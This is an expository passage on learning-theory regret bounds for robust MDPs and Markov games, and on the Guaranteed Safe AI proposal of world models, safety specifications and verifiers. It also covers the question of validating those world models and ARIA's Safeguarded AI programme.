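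### Regret against the worst-case value

An agent that doesn't know which hypotheses are true has to learn. Learning theorists use regret to measure how much reward the agent misses while learning. Regret is the difference between what a benchmark would have earned and what the agent earned. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round approaches zero.

The usual benchmark is the best fixed policy in hindsight. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that this benchmark is too demanding when an unseen opponent affects the transitions. ("Markov game" is another name for a stochastic game.) The proof uses a combination lock. At each of *H* steps, the agent chooses between two actions, and it gets a high reward only if every choice follows a secret code. The opponent scrambles the visible states at random in each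 episode, so the agent learns nothing until the episode ends. With 20 steps there are about a million codes, and the agent can do little better than try them one by one. Over *K* episodes, any algorithm's regret can be at least of order √(2^*H* × *K*), or of order *K* if that is smaller.

Tian and colleagues therefore compare the agent with the minimax value, which is the most it could guarantee against the worst opponent. The opponent could have changed the code every time, so the minimax value includes no reward for finding it.

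Appel and Kosoy use a similar benchmark for each hypothesis. Let *f*(*a*) be the lowest expected reward that *M*(*a*) allows. The regret over *T* rounds is

*T* × maxₐ *f*(*a*) − (the agent's expected total reward),

in the worst case over every environment in which *M* is true.

A good learner has low regret against every true hypothesis it considers, including the most favourable, so this is less pessimistic than it looks. Suppose the probability of a pedestrian on the short route varies from trip to trip, with a maximum of 0.1.

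| Hypothesis | True? | Lowest risk the robot can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| *q* can be anything | Yes | 0.1 (long route) |
| *q* is always at most 0.3 | Yes | 0.1 (long route) |
| *q* is always at most 0.1 | Yes | 0.075 (short route) |
| *q* is always at most 0.05 | No | 0.0625 (short route) |

If the robot considers all four, its average risk must approach 0.075 or less. Over 10,000 trips, that means at most 750 expected collisions plus the regret.

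### How fast can an agent learn?

Consider a model with *S* states and *A* actions that restarts after every *H* steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Tian and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm has a regret of at most

*H*² × *S*^(1/3) × *A*^(1/3) × *K*^(2/3)

once *K* is large enough. The bound doesn't depend on how many options the opponent has. The algorithm stores an estimated value for each state, rather than for each combination of actions, so it never needs to know what the opponent did. This suits a robust MDP, where the agent sees the next state but not the distribution from which chance drew it.

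Appel and Kosoy improve the dependence on the number of episodes. Their bound is

*H* × √(*S*³ × *A* × *K*).

One factor of *H* in the older bound comes from Tian and colleagues letting the rewards in an episode add up to *H*, while Appel and Kosoy scale them to about 1. With a thousand times as many episodes, the older bound on average regret falls by a factor of 10 and the newer one by a factor of 32. But the newer bound depends more heavily on the number of states. After adjusting for the scale of the rewards, the older formula gives the smaller value until *K* reaches *S*⁷ × *A*, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions.

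Appel and Kosoy's general method resembles the betting argument for confidence sequences. Each hypothesis has an imaginary gambler who bets against a shared forecast and profits if the forecast strays outside that hypothesis's set. The algorithm chooses forecasts that keep the gamblers' total wealth constant whatever happens. The gambler for a true hypothesis can never hold more than this total, which limits how wrong the forecasts can be in total. With 1,000 hypotheses and 99% confidence, the sum of the expected squared errors stays below ln(2 × 1,000/0.01) ≈ 12, however long the agent runs. Another gambler bets that rewards will be lower than forecast, which keeps the forecasts from being too optimistic. The agent then looks for a policy that either has low regret or helps distinguish the hypotheses.

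There are infinitely many robust MDPs, so that case needs a modified algorithm, which considers only simple hypotheses. Each one constrains what happens after one recommended action per state and step, and allows anything to happen after the other actions. Appel and Kosoy prove that low regret against these hypotheses guarantees low regret against all the rest. But the algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret proportional to √*K* times a polynomial in *H*, *S* and *A*.

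*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that Appel and Kosoy's result also doesn't settle the problem Tian and colleagues studied. In Appel and Kosoy's benchmark, nature responds to the agent's current action, while in Tian and colleagues' problem both sides move at once. In the earlier example with rewards of 100 − 50*x* and 50 + 50*x*, the agent can guarantee 55 if nature sees its action and 75 if not. A learner that earns 60 per round therefore has no regret by the first standard but a regret of 15 per round by the second.

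*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) proves a regret bound proportional to √*K* for simultaneous moves. Its benchmark is stricter than the minimax value because it counts only the policies that the opponent used. The algorithm is inefficient because it keeps up to (*HK* + 1)^*S* tables of predicted losses, which is about 10³⁷ for *H* = 5 steps, *K* = 1,000 episodes and *S* = 10 states. The paper lists a polynomial-time algorithm as an open problem.

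They also show why it is hard to do better than *K*^(2/3) with the earlier, efficient approach. Suppose a state causes no loss for 990,000 rounds and then a loss of 1 in each of the next 10,000. The average over all rounds is only 0.01 at the end. Decisions that lead to this state therefore rely on estimates that total less than 100 over those 10,000 rounds, while the actual loss is 10,000. Giving recent rounds more weight reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier.

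### Hidden states and crisp causal laws

All these regret bounds for games and robust MDPs assume that the agent sees the state. A supra-POMDP has a hidden state, as a POMDP does, and uses credal sets to describe the initial state and each transition.

Infra-Bayesian theory also has a more general kind of hypothesis, the crisp causal law, which doesn't mention states. It starts from a set of environments, each of which gives the probability of the next observation based on all past actions and observations and the current action. For each policy, the law gives the set of distributions over complete histories that those environments can produce, together with the mixtures and limits of those distributions.

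Every supra-POMDP gives a crisp causal law, because each way nature can behave in the model defines an environment. Conversely, given any crisp causal law, we can build a supra-POMDP that has that law. Its hidden state consists of an environment and the history so far. At the start, nature picks any environment compatible with the law, and it makes no further choices. Each observation is then drawn from that environment's probabilities and added to the history. The two descriptions can therefore express the same hypotheses, but the construction gives no practical algorithm, since the model generally has infinitely many states.

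Supra-MDPs can't express every crisp causal law. Suppose nature writes down a bet on a fair coin before the toss, and the agent sees the coin and then the bet. The bet matches the coin with probability 1/2, whatever nature wrote. A supra-POMDP can include the bet in the hidden state before the toss. A supra-MDP's state must be visible, so it can include the bet only after the coin has landed. Nature might have written either result, so the credal sets after heads and after tails must both allow either bet. Nothing links the two sets, so nature can match the coin every time.

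### Why low regret is not safety

A regret bound limits the total reward lost while learning but doesn't prevent an irreversible mistake. To find out how dangerous doing nothing is for the tigers, the group would have to do nothing for a while, and it couldn't use what it learned if the tigers died out in the meantime. Over five years, the extinction probability would be between 0.34 and 0.67, compared with 0.27 under management.

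The bounds for games and robust MDPs avoid this problem by assuming that every episode starts afresh. That assumption may be reasonable for a delivery robot that returns to its depot, but not for a tiger population or a person the robot has hit. Without restarts, no learner can do well in every environment. If one of two doors leads to permanent disaster and nothing shows which, any agent that must go through one has at least a 50% chance of picking the wrong door in one of the two possible worlds.

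Even with restarts, low average regret allows many accidents. If the robot's regret after *K* trips is √*K* collisions, it may cause 100 extra collisions in its first 10,000 trips and 1,000 in its first million, even though the average falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per trip. An operator who can't accept the early collisions needs a shield or some other restriction on what the robot may try, and the engineer has to design it from what they know before learning starts.

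### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build safety cases for advanced AI from such prior knowledge. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or at least a quantitative bound, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

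The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, also allow effects that can't really happen. Merging the tiger states is a small example of this over-approximation.

The proposal allows both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. In the Bayesian case, an engineer can spread probability over several world models. People are too complex to model both accurately and understandably, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing them by non-determinism. The verifier then has to check the specification for every behaviour the model allows.

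The two kinds of uncertainty can appear in the same calculation. Suppose the engineer is 90% confident that the robot's street is an ordinary one, where *q* is at most 0.2. With probability 0.1 it is near a school, where *q* could be anything. Using the worst-case risks from earlier, the short route has a risk of at most

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12,

which is over the operator's limit of 0.1. A robot that obeys its sensor has a risk of at most

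0.9 × 0.076 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.082.

This is within the limit, although the bound is an average over the engineer's uncertainty. If the street is near a school, the risk could be 0.14.

### Can anyone validate the world model?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own possible errors, in reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.90 after 100 steps but only 0.37 after 1,000. A bound of 0.99 over 1,000 steps requires ε to be about one in 100,000.

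The value of ε has to come from outside the proof. Even if it was right on average in tests, it may be too low for the policy in use. A policy that does well in the model may do so because it visits the states where the model is too optimistic.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This seems to be their weakest reply, because a dangerous system needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. Humans might also be unable to check the system's model.

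Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They give the example of a self-driving car that passes its road tests before other drivers get used to it and start to drive more aggressively around it. The test result then no longer applies, and nobody could tell from the test record which assumption failed. If the engineer had written the assumption into a model, someone could monitor it while the car was on the road. This is a good argument for having a world model, but it doesn't show that the model's numbers are right.

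Better theorem provers won't settle whether a model omits something that can happen. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proofs about even simple programs were often hard to produce, and hoped that machine learning would help. By November 2026, Liu and colleagues were using OpenAI's GPT-6 to develop parts of their regret proof. Making proofs easier to produce helps the verifier, but it doesn't show whether a tiger population can suffer an epidemic that the model omits.

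### Do worst-case sets forbid everything?

An engineer who is unsure of the model can widen its sets until they almost certainly contain the truth. But widening them to the extreme lets nature decide everything, and then the delivery robot can't leave its depot.

The usual reply is to widen only the poorly understood parts of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining rigorous models of engineered components, such as sensors, with weaker models of social behaviour. This is enough for the robot, because the long route meets the operator's limit whatever the pedestrian does. Likewise, even if the extinction probability without management could be anything from 0 to 1, the group could still keep the yearly risk at 0.06 by managing the tigers.

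This works as long as the engineer has a good understanding of the effects of at least one acceptable action. A chatbot that gives medical or financial advice may have no such action except refusing to answer, because nearly everything it does affects the world through what people do next. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with the specification, since whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world.

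Learning can narrow the sets in practice, and the regret bounds show that an agent can benefit from a narrow hypothesis without knowing beforehand that it is true. But the bounds don't make that hypothesis a safety guarantee, because a pedestrian who has stayed away so far may still appear on every later trip.

### The ARIA programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, and also helped fund Appel and Kosoy's paper. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the £59 million programme aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical software and the physical systems it controls.

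The theory teams are developing languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates that a computer can check efficiently. The languages have to represent different sources of uncertainty and support models that safely over-approximate a wide range of applications. As of 2026, ARIA lists Kosoy's project on learning theory and several others as closed, which does not imply that they failed. Active projects include Alessandro Abate's at Oxford on certifying AI agents and Mirco Giacobbe's at Birmingham on certificates for temporal logic. Other parts of the programme cover software tools, applications and the use of these methods in society.

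The current funding call is for cybersecurity, where model error may be easier to control than on a street. A program's code largely determines what it does next, so an engineer needs few estimated probabilities and can treat an attacker's inputs as non-deterministic, without assigning them probabilities. The proof covers hardware faults and employees who give away their passwords only if the model includes them.
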